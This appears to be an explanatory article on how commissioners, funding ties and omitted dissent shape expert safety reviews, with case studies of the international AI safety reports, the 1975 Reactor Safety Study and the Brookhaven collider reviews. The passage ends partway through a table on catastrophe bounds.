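# Conflicts of interest and omitted dissent in commissioned expert reviews of risk and safety

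## What commissioned reviews are and how conflicts of interest affect them

A commissioned review is an expert assessment requested by a body with a stake in the answer, called the commissioner. The commissioner may be a company that wants to know whether its chemical plant is safe, or an agency that has to defend a reactor programme. It usually sets the scope of the review, whether or not it pays for the work. Commissioners often have good reasons to ask for a review. They may lack the expertise in-house or expect the public to distrust their own assessment, and an outside engineer can find a fault that their staff missed. But the commissioner usually hopes for a particular answer, and it also influences how the reviewers reach theirs.

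A regulator's inspection differs from a commissioned review because the law lets the inspector enter a site, demand records and impose penalties, and the company does not set the inspector's terms. In journal peer review, an editor with no product to defend picks the referees. A statutory audit is closer to a commissioned review, since the company often chooses and pays the auditor, but the law requires the audit and sets what it must cover. Some reviews are called peer review even though an agency has in substance commissioned them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues in *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* (2025) that when US health and environmental agencies send their science out for "external peer review", political officials choose the reviewers and control the process, largely without disclosure.

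A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a reviewer's judgement, whether or not it does. McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, borrow a two-part definition: a person is required to exercise judgement on another's behalf, and has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. By this definition, a scientist's speaking fees from a manufacturer become a conflict once an agency asks the scientist to judge the manufacturer's product. They liken the conflict to a gene that makes a disease, in this case bias, more likely but not certain. A bank statement can establish a conflict even when bias in a single judgement would be very hard to prove.

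### How a commissioner can shape the result

A commissioned review can be too favourable even if nobody lies, because the client chooses the expert. Suppose a company wants an expert to call its ageing chemical tank safe. Competent engineers differ in how much corrosion they will tolerate, and the company may know from past work where each of them stands, or it can ask around. If one competent engineer in five would pass the tank, a company that consults one at random has a 20% chance of a pass. A company that can quietly try up to five, and keep the first favourable opinion, has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Replacing an adviser who will not give the wanted opinion with one who will is called opinion shopping.

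A company that commissions an engineer to review one of its tanks can influence the review in several ways, each of which could pass for ordinary project management. It sets the question, and asking whether the tank meets the building code of its day can produce a reassuring answer even when asking whether it could fail in the next ten years would not. It can also leave the pipework out of the scope. The engineer works from measurements the company supplies and has no way to tell if any are missing. The company pays the fee and has nine more tanks due for review next year, work the engineer may want. It comments on the draft, and may suggest changing "unsafe without repair" to "would benefit from further monitoring". Finally, it decides whether to publish the review and which sentence to quote to the neighbours.

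The early steps of a review, such as setting the question and choosing the reviewers, are probably harder to police than later edits, which can be found by comparing drafts. A narrow question leaves no trace of the wider one. An industry group that faces a new regulation may ask a friendly legislator to fund a study of the agency's reasoning by the National Academies, the private non-profit body that advises the US government on science, according to *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies* (2006), by Merrill Goozner and Corrie Maudlin of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a US health-advocacy group. The paper adds that public-interest groups lobby for studies of their own. It also describes how the choice of reviewers caused trouble in 1980, when the Academies' Food and Nutrition Board announced that most Americans did not need to eat less cholesterol.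 Reporters then found that three of the board's members were food-company officials and two more had consulted for egg producers, and the Academies overhauled the board.

### Three fates of dissent

Dissent is a reasoned disagreement with a review's conclusion or method, and it can come from a panel member, a consultant, an employee or an outside expert. The drafters may print it with the dissenter's name, soften the review's wording to reflect it, or leave it out. If they only change "the risk is low" to "the risk is probably low", readers don't learn that one reviewer in nine thought the risk was high. Omitted dissent becomes public only if the dissenter publishes it elsewhere or someone discloses the review's files.

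Reviewers sometimes absorb an objection into the agreed text because the objector has persuaded them, and the text improves. In other cases, the new wording hides a disagreement that a decision-maker would have wanted to know about. Readers cannot tell from the final wording which of these happened.

Yoshua Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) is a clear example of a commissioned review that printed dissent. The UK government commissioned the work from Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, after hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and an interim edition was published in May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed, including an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The government supplied the secretariat and kept the copyright, but it had less at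 stake than a company seeking approval for its own product. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the government had agreed to the writers' complete independence.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024), a short set of principles and procedures, set the rules for dissent before the review itself was written. It gave the chair the final decision on scope, wording and the choice of writers. The chair and secretariat were to seek consensus on the panel. If panel members still disagreed after seeing a near-final draft, they could have their differences noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers and senior advisers were given no such right.

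The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* has a page near the back headed "Differing views", with two notes, both from one member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe. In the first, Seoighe raised a concern that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". Seoighe accepted that the text left the future open, but thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the second, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and include regulatory as well as technical remedies. Seoighe also asked that they cover human-rights assessments, calling the absence of these "a significant omission".

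This dissent is mild, since neither note disputes a particular finding, and no reply from the chair follows. But a reader can see who objected and to what, and can check the complaint about tone against the text. In the executive summary, by contrast, the contributors state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", without saying there who disagrees about what. The body of the text gives more detail in places, for instance that some experts expect AI progress to slow while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely, but it attaches no contributor's name to either view.

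Later editions dropped the page. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept the general sentence about disagreement, but its table of contents lists no "Differing views", although Seoighe was still on the panel. The contents of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) list none either. Since the original rules also allowed footnotes, a missing page does not prove that the panel was unanimous. The series also moved away from the scope Seoighe had asked for. The 2026 edition still covers manipulation and human autonomy, but it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The United States, whose nominees had sat on the first two panels, declined to back the 2026 edition. Unlike a signed note, a refusal of that kind gives readers no argument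 to weigh.

### The funding effect

The funding effect is the documented tendency of sponsored work to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured it in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, published in *JAMA* in 1998. They sorted 106 review articles on second-hand smoke by conclusion and by whether their authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

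| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Concluded "harmful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without tobacco ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 39 | 67 | 106 |

The odds of a "not harmful" verdict are the number of such verdicts divided by the number of "harmful" ones. For authors with ties the odds are 29 ÷ 2 = 14.5. For authors without ties they are 10 ÷ 65, or about 0.154. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the crude odds ratio:

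(29 × 65) ÷ (2 × 10) = 1,885 ÷ 20 ≈ 94

Authors with ties were about seven times as likely as the others to conclude that second-hand smoke is not harmful (94% against 13%). The odds ratio of 94 does not mean they were 94 times as likely to do so, because odds ratios become much larger than the ratio of proportions when nearly everyone in a group reaches the same conclusion. Small changes in the data can then also change the odds ratio greatly. If one of the 29 reviews had gone the other way, it would have been about 61.

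A crude ratio could also mislead if authors with ties had written worse reviews, or written them earlier, when the evidence was thinner. Barnes and Bero therefore adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. The adjusted odds ratio was 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is very wide, mostly because the smallest cell contains only two reviews, but even its lower end is a large effect. The adjustment hardly changed the estimate, so the measured differences between the articles explain very little of the gap.

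Tobacco is an extreme case. Cochrane, an international network that compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence, has published two broader studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled comparisons of drug and device studies. Those with industry sponsors reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the rest (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (Camilla Hansen and colleagues, 2019) examined reviews of evidence, which are more like commissioned safety reviews. Reviews whose authors had financial conflicts reached favourable conclusions 1.98 times as often as other reviews (1.26 to 3.11). These are ratios of proportions, so the comparable figure from the tobacco study is seven, not 94. The estimate for favourable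 conclusions is higher for reviews than for primary studies, as one might expect because review authors have more room for judgement, though the confidence intervals overlap.

Both Cochrane studies hint at where the effect arises. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials did no worse than others on the standard checks for bias, and somewhat better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives the drug. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their results. Hansen and colleagues remained uncertain whether conflicts of interest were associated with different results, as opposed to different conclusions. A sponsor can get a favorable conclusion without bad data by choosing a weak comparison drug beforehand and having the results summarized generously afterwards.

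None of this shows that a particular sponsored review is wrong. Part of the association may arise because sponsors choose work likely to favor them, not because their funding changes the conclusions. A drug company prefers to pay for trials of drugs it has reason to think will work, and a tobacco company could seek out scientists who already doubted the harm. In the table, ten reviews by authors without ties also found no harm from second-hand smoke, while two by authors with ties did find harm. The reviews that found no harm were wrong because the evidence shows that second-hand smoke is harmful, and a reader has to check that evidence to know this.

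The table does change how much weight a verdict deserves. If 29 of 31 authors with tobacco ties conclude "not harmful", one more such conclusion from the same group adds almost no information, because readers could already expect it. The two who found harm deserve extra attention because they went against their apparent interest. We can only infer how far this applies to reviews of reactors or AI models. A similar table would be hard to compile, because few such systems have dozens of reviews, and fewer still have a comparison group written by people without ties.

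### Safeguards, and the shortage of experts without ties

Disclosure is the easiest and most common safeguard. Reviewers declare their ties so that readers can give their conclusions less weight, which works only if readers see the declarations. Goozner and Maudlin checked 320 members of 21 National Academies committees and found that 56 of them, or 18%, had direct financial ties within the previous five years to companies or industries with a stake in the outcome. The Academies had made such ties public in only 46% of cases. Recusal goes further by removing the person with the tie from the discussion or the vote. Since 1997, US law has allowed a member of a federally funded Academies committee to have a relevant conflict only if the Academies disclose it and judge it unavoidable.

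Balancing a panel means accepting that members have leanings and trying to offset them. Goozner and Maudlin counted 66 members with pro-industry positions and nine with close links to environmental or public-interest groups. They proposed a limit of three pro-industry scientists per committee, with at least as many public-health scientists. Their group campaigns on these issues and defined the categories itself, so the two counts are less reliable than the 18% figure. They did not judge whether the Academies' conclusions were wrong.

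Other safeguards concern funding and publication. With pooled or third-party funding, several sponsors pay into a fund and somebody else picks the reviewers, so no single sponsor can reward or punish them. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, gets its core funding jointly from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. A contractual right to publish lets reviewers release results the commissioner dislikes, but it doesn't fix a question that was too narrow from the start. Lawmakers have begun to write some of these protections into rules for AI auditors.

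The main objection to excluding every expert with a tie is that the people who know a subject well often have ties to it. McComas and colleagues call this the "shared pool" dilemma, in which the qualities that attract an agency to a scientist also attract the regulated industry. They treat it as an assumption that needs checking, since universities train new experts every year and nobody has settled what counts as expertise. AI has the same difficulty, since many evaluators have ties to the companies whose models they assess.

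For the interim edition of the international AI report, Bengio excluded input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. The exclusion was incomplete, because Japan's nominee to the advisory panel came from Sony. In the same edition, Bengio wrote that companies had been the main driver of recent advances and did some of the research on risk, and he invited them to submit evidence for the next one. Within eight months, the 2025 edition had named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among its industry reviewers, and Bengio and colleagues added OpenAI in 2026. The writers kept control of the content throughout.

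The best evidence on the shortage comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes advice on medicines from committees of outside scientists. The FDA can grant a waiver to a member with a financial conflict if, for example, the need for that person's expertise outweighs it. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) examined 124 standing members at 16 meetings. They combined each member's publications, citations and years of experience into one index of expertise. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on this index, compared with 0.31 for members without them. They looked for substitutes for 17 of the members with waivers and found 70 candidates who matched or beat that group's average score. Many of the 70 seemed likely to need waivers too, and the researchers concluded that the prospect of a conflict-free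 panel was "speculative".

That study was itself a commissioned review, paid for by the FDA, which worried about losing its best advisers if it stopped granting waivers. Ackerley and colleagues never asked any of the 70 whether they would serve, so they could not show that a panel without conflicts was impossible. They also found practically no correlation between a member's expertise and the dollar value of the conflict, which had a median of $14,500. If that holds more widely, an agency could turn away the people with the largest stakes without losing the most expert ones.

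McComas and colleagues, working with the FDA commissioner's office, surveyed committee members at 11 meetings in 2003, and 92 of the 139 replied. The respondents rated the impartiality of the process highly, at an average of 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and many seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by those with minor conflicts. All of them had passed the screening they were rating, so the survey is better evidence of what advisers find tolerable than of whether conflicts of interest affect their advice.

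Votes are a better test. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *JAMA*, studied FDA drug committees and found that excluding members with conflicts would have made the margin less favourable to the drug in most meetings but would not have reversed any majority. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, found that members whose only financial tie was to the company behind the drug voted in its favour more often than members without ties, and that this tendency was stronger among those who sat on the company's advisory boards. Members who also had ties to its competitors did not show this tendency. If the shortage of experts is real, these results support excluding only people who depend on the one company under review, and admitting those who have worked across the industry as long as their ties are disclosed.

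## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In 1972 it commissioned a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was and how much harm one would do. A finding of high risk would have hurt the industry the AEC promoted and cast doubt on the licences it had granted. Congress abolished the AEC before the study was finished. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced it as regulator, completed the study and published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known by its report number, WASH-1400.

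The AEC began the Reactor Safety Study in-house, to provide a basis for its recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, according to a statement to Congress by Hendrie (1979), who by then chaired the NRC. The act limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and Congress would have to decide whether to renew it.

The AEC already had an accident study, which it was reluctant to cite. WASH-740, produced by Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1957, estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. It assumed the worst weather and no containment building to hold in the radioactivity, and paid little attention to how likely such an accident was. An update in 1964–65, for the larger reactors then being planned, raised the figures to as many as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion. The AEC did not publish the update, and its drafts became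 public only in 1973, after opponents of nuclear power requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Reactor Safety Study, which had begun a year earlier, would state that the public had widely misunderstood the earlier results.

Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study while serving as an AEC consultant. Saul Levine, an AEC employee, managed it day to day, mostly at AEC headquarters. It took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The NRC called the team independent because Rasmussen reported directly to the commission and received no direction beyond a general charter. The team was therefore separate from the AEC's operating and licensing staff but still answered to the AEC.

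Some people inside the AEC doubted that anyone could do the study. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the AEC's safety advisers, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study's charter included a warning that the results would be imprecise in some respects.

### Event trees, fault trees and independent failures

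No commercial reactor had ever melted its core, so the team had to estimate the probability of a meltdown from smaller failures that engineers had seen. It did this with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces back through everything that could have caused it.

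Suppose that a core melts only if a pipe breaks, the main emergency pump fails and the backup pump fails too. A fault tree supplies the figure for each pump. If a pump fails whenever its motor burns out (6 times in 1,000) or its valve sticks (4 times in 1,000), it fails about once in 100 attempts to start it. If a pipe also breaks once in 100 years, the yearly probability of the whole sequence is

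1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, used the same round numbers to explain why the approach is attractive. Each small failure happens often enough for engineers to measure its frequency, even though nobody has seen the accident.

The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose the two pumps share a power cable, so that when the main pump fails, the backup fails one time in ten. The sequence now has a probability of

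1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

This is ten times higher, although each pump alone may still fail only once in 100 attempts. An engineer who checked each pump's record separately would see nothing wrong.

In March 1975, while the study team was finishing its work, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama caused a serious common cause failure, disabling several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The builders had broken the rules for keeping the systems' cables apart. The operators improvised and shut the reactor down safely. The team added an analysis of the fire in an appendix, but Lewis and colleagues noted that a reader of the study would not have learned that fire was an important cause of accidents.

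The team did try to allow for common causes, sometimes by a method that its critics found indefensible. It made one calculation that assumed no link between the failures and another that assumed a strong link, then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two results multiplied together. For the failure of three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, the figures were roughly these:

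| Assumption | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The rods fail independently, each 1 time in 10,000 | (1/10,000)³ | 1 in a trillion |
| When one rod fails, all fail 1% of the time | 1/10,000 × 1/100 | 1 in a million |
| The study's estimate | geometric mean of the two | 1 in a billion |

An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times the study's estimate. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and they thought the lower figure too absurd to use as a bound. An estimate of one in a billion is also hard to take at face value because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is much larger.

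The error mattered less to the final results than the factor of 500 suggests. The same reviewers used a defect that inspectors had found in a German reactor's shutdown system to estimate that a reactor would fail to shut down on demand about 6 times in 100,000, which was four to five times the study's own figure.

### The executive summary and the meteorites

The report was nearly a foot thick, and most of the public and the policymakers who read any of it read the executive summary. In the summary, the NRC estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year and predicted that the most likely melt would cause no immediate deaths. It estimated that, with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years. It considered a meteorite just as likely to kill 1,000 people in a US population centre, and estimated that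 a hurricane would kill that many every 25 years.

Notes under the graphs in the summary said the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five either way, so "one in a million" could mean anything from one in 200,000 to one in 5 million. The sentence about meteorites and the table comparing reactors with hurricanes and air crashes gave no such range.

The comparison also counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote explained that there were no matching data on delayed harm from the other hazards, which was a fair reason to leave it out of the graphs. But most of the harm from reactor accidents is delayed. By the summary's figures, an accident with a yearly probability of one in a million per reactor would kill fewer than ten people soon afterward and cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades. If that rate lasted for 30 years, the total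 would be about 5,100. The summary did report the cancers a few pages later, where it compared them with the 17,000 that the exposed population would have had every year anyway.

The main volume gave careful readers more reason to doubt the numbers than the summary did. In its first chapter, the NRC printed the charter's warning about imprecision and admitted that earlier uses of these techniques had generally produced failure rates too low to match common experience. The team had studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. But Lewis and colleagues complained that two chapters of the main volume also presented the results in a way that suggested the risk was acceptable, although the summary had expressly left that judgement to society.

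When the NRC published the study, it used the most reassuring figures. According to Hendrie, the NRC announced in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. It also quoted its chairman at the time calling the report "a soundly based and impressive work".

### What happened to the reviewers' comments

The team had circulated a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters in reply from environmental groups, federal agencies, reactor manufacturers and utilities. It grouped similar comments and answered them in a new appendix. The NRC said in its press release that the team had carefully considered all 1,800 pages of comments.

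Lewis and colleagues went through the record and accepted the grouping as reasonable, but found that the staff had often been defensive and had evaded or ignored some good criticisms. Several reviewers had asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's graphs "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", but the team neither made the change nor explained why not. One company told the panel that it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that, by its count, 34 remained in the final version.

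Another reply was wrong. Reviewers had worried that a melted core could contaminate groundwater. The team answered that if the water drained into a fairly small river, the radioactive strontium in the river would stay well below the permitted level. The panel redid the calculation with the study's own numbers, which implied a release of over 100 curies a day, and found that the strontium would exceed the limit tenfold.

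The panel did not put all the blame on the team. Reviewers had little time, and the report had no index, which made it very hard to follow any calculation from start to finish. Many of the people competent to check it worked for the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions". In this case, the shared-pool problem reduced the number of critics. The panel also thought many of the comments were worthless, and that NRC staff under constant attack had stopped telling the good ones from the bad.

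The reactor safety study group of the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, was among those that commented. Its 1975 report called for a much larger programme of safety research. The group did not review WASH-1400, as Physics Today explained when it printed the group's summary, but people sometimes cite the report as a verdict on that study.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, went further than any other critic. Its 1977 report examined how the study team had handled quality assurance, the checks that a plant has been built as designed. The Union had obtained two memos in which a team member named Gilbert described two ways to treat the subject. The team could look only for evidence that quality assurance was adequate, or it could consider the defects that inspectors had found. Gilbert preferred the second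 approach, but listed among its disadvantages that audits mostly turn up bad news and that an objective reader might wonder if the truth was even worse. The study's final report left out a long section on quality assurance. Daniel Ford, the Union's executive director, accused the team of deliberate dishonesty.

Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge because the team had not adopted the first approach, but they said that even considering it seriously deserved "strong disapprobation". They heard two explanations for the missing section. The team said that the material was not relevant to its task. Gilbert told the panel that the facts in the section were indisputable and should give the public confidence in the inspectors, but that Rasmussen and Levine had been right to leave it out because opponents of nuclear power could have misused it. These explanations do not fit together well. Gilbert,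 who approved of the decision, was describing a commissioned review that dropped accurate information because of who might quote it. The panel treated the section as one of many omissions made for various reasons and did not pursue the matter.

### The Lewis review

In July 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member panel to review the study because Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, had written to the agency about his misgivings, especially over the executive summary. This too was a commissioned review, and the agency that commissioned it had published and praised the study.

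Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had also led the American Physical Society's group, chaired the panel. The NRC deliberately mixed past critics of the study with past defenders and newcomers. Frank von Hippel came from Princeton, Fredrik Zachariasen from the California Institute of Technology, William Rowe from the Environmental Protection Agency, and Herbert Kouts and Robert Budnitz from the government-funded laboratories at Brookhaven and Berkeley. Walter Loewenstein worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities fund. In August 1978, a month before the panel reported, Budnitz became deputy director of the NRC's research office. Hendrie disclosed the appointment in a note to the NRC's statement.

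On paper, the panel had several kinds of conflict of interest. Lewis wrote in his covering letter that the commissioners had never tried to influence the panel's members. The report itself is better evidence of this than the letter, since it embarrassed the NRC on almost every point that Udall had raised.

The panel's central finding was that the study's error bands, the range within which the true probability should lie, were too narrow. It was certain that a factor of five was too small, though it could not say what the right factor was. Lewis and colleagues also could not tell whether the study's figure for a core melt was too high or too low, because they had no way to balance its pessimistic assumptions against its optimistic ones. The study gave operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, for example, as they had at Browns Ferry. It was too optimistic in other areas,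 above all in its treatment of common causes, and the panel was not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed. Lewis made the same distinction between the estimate and its error bands on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

EPRI's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's numbers were probably quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. That conclusion suited the utilities that paid for EPRI's work, but Loewenstein, an EPRI employee, had signed the Lewis Committee's more cautious conclusion.

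The panel was blunter about the peer review, which it found inadequate, and the executive summary, which it called a poor description of the report, written in a soothing tone for the public. It thought the NRC should have issued any comparison with other risks as a separate document.

The panel also praised the study warmly, which later accounts tend to omit. It said that the method was sound and that the study gave the most complete picture of reactor accidents then available. It also said the NRC should use such analysis more, particularly to compare types of accident, which does not require the absolute numbers to be right. The study had already found that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) were important sources of risk, and the panel complained that the NRC had not changed its research or regulation enough to reflect those findings.

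The panel printed von Hippel's dissent in three footnotes marked with his initials. In two, he doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complex as a reactor and be confident that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone could show. In the third, he dissociated himself from the section that cleared the team of dishonesty. None of the footnotes gives his reasons at any length, but the third shows that the finding on dishonesty, perhaps the one the NRC most needed, was not unanimous.

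### The NRC's response and Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the panel's findings. According to the statement Hendrie sent to Congress, the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using the parts of the study that rested on good data, and it supported wider use of the method.

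To correct the record, the NRC also told its staff to send the panel's report to every known recipient of the study, in the United States and abroad, and to attach it to any copy of the study or its summary they handed out in future. The staff also had to find out which past licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers. Few organizations that commission safety reviews have done as much to make sure readers also see the criticism. But by then the summary had been circulating for more than three years.

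Sixty-nine days later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

A single accident cannot show whether WASH-1400 estimated the probability of a core melt correctly. By the time of the accident, US commercial reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years. Over 400 reactor-years, the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year implies a 2% chance of a core melt, and the upper end of its range, one in 4,000, implies about 10%. The accident is therefore evidence that the estimate was too low or the range too narrow, and the panel had already said that the range was too narrow. The reactor was also of a different make from the one pressurised-water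 reactor that the team had analysed, which shows the danger of generalising from two plants to a hundred.

In other respects, the study's findings matched the accident at Three Mile Island fairly well. The accident involved a small leak made worse by human error, a kind of sequence the study had singled out. Six months earlier, the panel had warned that the NRC was neglecting such sequences. The summary also correctly predicted that a typical core melt would kill nobody outright. Its prediction of less than $1 million in property damage was correct only because it excluded damage to the plant itself, where the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

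After the accident, the NRC and the industry took up the method in earnest, and under the name probabilistic risk assessment it became the standard way to analyse reactor safety. The NRC's successor to WASH-1400, NUREG-1150, appeared in December 1990 and analysed five plants individually. This time the NRC set up a committee to review the second draft, and the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, ran its own. Taylor (1990), in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, sent both committees' reports to the NRC's commissioners before the staff issued the final version, so the commissioners could read the reviews themselves and did not have to rely on the study team's account.

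## Particle collider safety reviews, 1999–2008

The Reactor Safety Study could estimate the chance of a meltdown from past failures of pumps and valves. Physicists judging whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth had no comparable small failures to count, so they argued from theory and astronomy. The laboratories that commissioned their reviews had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and in one case billions, on the machines.

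A collider drives two beams of particles into each other at almost the speed of light. In July 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island in New York, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law-review article on the dispute, recounts that a reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American*, worried that RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the magazine that this was not credible, but added that RHIC might conceivably create strangelets.

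A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter built partly from strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary atoms. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract an atomic nucleus, absorb it and go on to the next until it had converted the whole planet. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but reporters began asking about it.

### The Brookhaven review

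Before the end of the month John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists for a report on the disaster scenarios: Wilczek, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton; Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. None was on Brookhaven's staff, but Busza led one of RHIC's experiments and so had a professional stake in the collider starting on time. The four finished in late September and, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), found no reason to delay RHIC.

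In May 2000, the panel of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues revised its report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. In the revised version, the panel dismissed black holes because gravity between the colliding particles would be too weak by a factor of at least 10²². It also considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. It gave most of its attention to strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough and carry a negative charge, and RHIC would have to be able to make one. The panel thought each of these conditions unlikely on theoretical grounds.

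The panel also argued from observation. Cosmic rays are particles, mostly atomic nuclei, that cross space at enormous speeds, and they have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and the panel estimated that it has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface at the energies of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

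However, cosmic rays hitting the Moon are an imperfect comparison for collider collisions. A cosmic ray strikes a nucleus at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at high speed, and a strangelet might break up in the lunar rock before it could do any harm. In a collider, two nuclei meet head-on and their momentum can cancel, which could leave a strangelet almost at rest near matter it could consume.

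In October 1999, three physicists associated with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, argued that stars were better evidence of safety than the Moon. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz noted that cosmic rays sometimes collide with each other in space and leave their products nearly at rest. Any dangerous strangelets made this way would drift into stars and blow them up, but astronomers see only about five exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years. The three physicists used this rate to derive an upper limit of two in a billion on the chance of a catastrophe in each year of running RHIC.

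CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions, so Johnson doubts that the paper was a selfless favour to Brookhaven. But a delay at RHIC could also have helped CERN, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. The three had interests on both sides, and they exposed a flaw in the Brookhaven report before proposing a fix.

Their repair also had a gap, because a strangelet that lasted only a fraction of a second would decay in space long before it reached a star but might survive long enough at RHIC to start converting matter. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found several ways the two astronomical arguments could fail, some of them new. Kent added that none of them weakened the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

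In their revision, Jaffe and colleagues accepted that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could defeat both arguments, and said that they ultimately relied on theory. They credited the point about short-lived strangelets to "others". Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome who had headed the Pugwash Conferences, a disarmament group, compared the two versions in *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth* (2001). He noticed that the revised report's reference list thanks Wagner and Kent for correspondence on the strangelet point, but that the text never refers to this note. The panel had therefore taken the dissent seriously enough to change its argument, but gave readers hardly any way to find out who had raised it.

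Calogero also noticed that the later version omitted the original report's last sentence, in which the panel claimed to demonstrate that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance" about strangelets. Two physicists had already quoted that sentence in *Nature*. Calogero trusted the experts' conclusion and was not seriously worried about RHIC, but he thought the reports occasionally seemed "biased towards allaying fears". In private conversation, many colleagues had seemed to him more concerned about public relations than about stating the facts objectively.

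### How many deaths a small bound allows

For his other criticism, which needed no particle physics, Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the published limits on the chance of a catastrophe by the six billion people then alive. The table shows the results for four of the limits, each for a ten-year run of RHIC.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that limit |
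|---|---|---|
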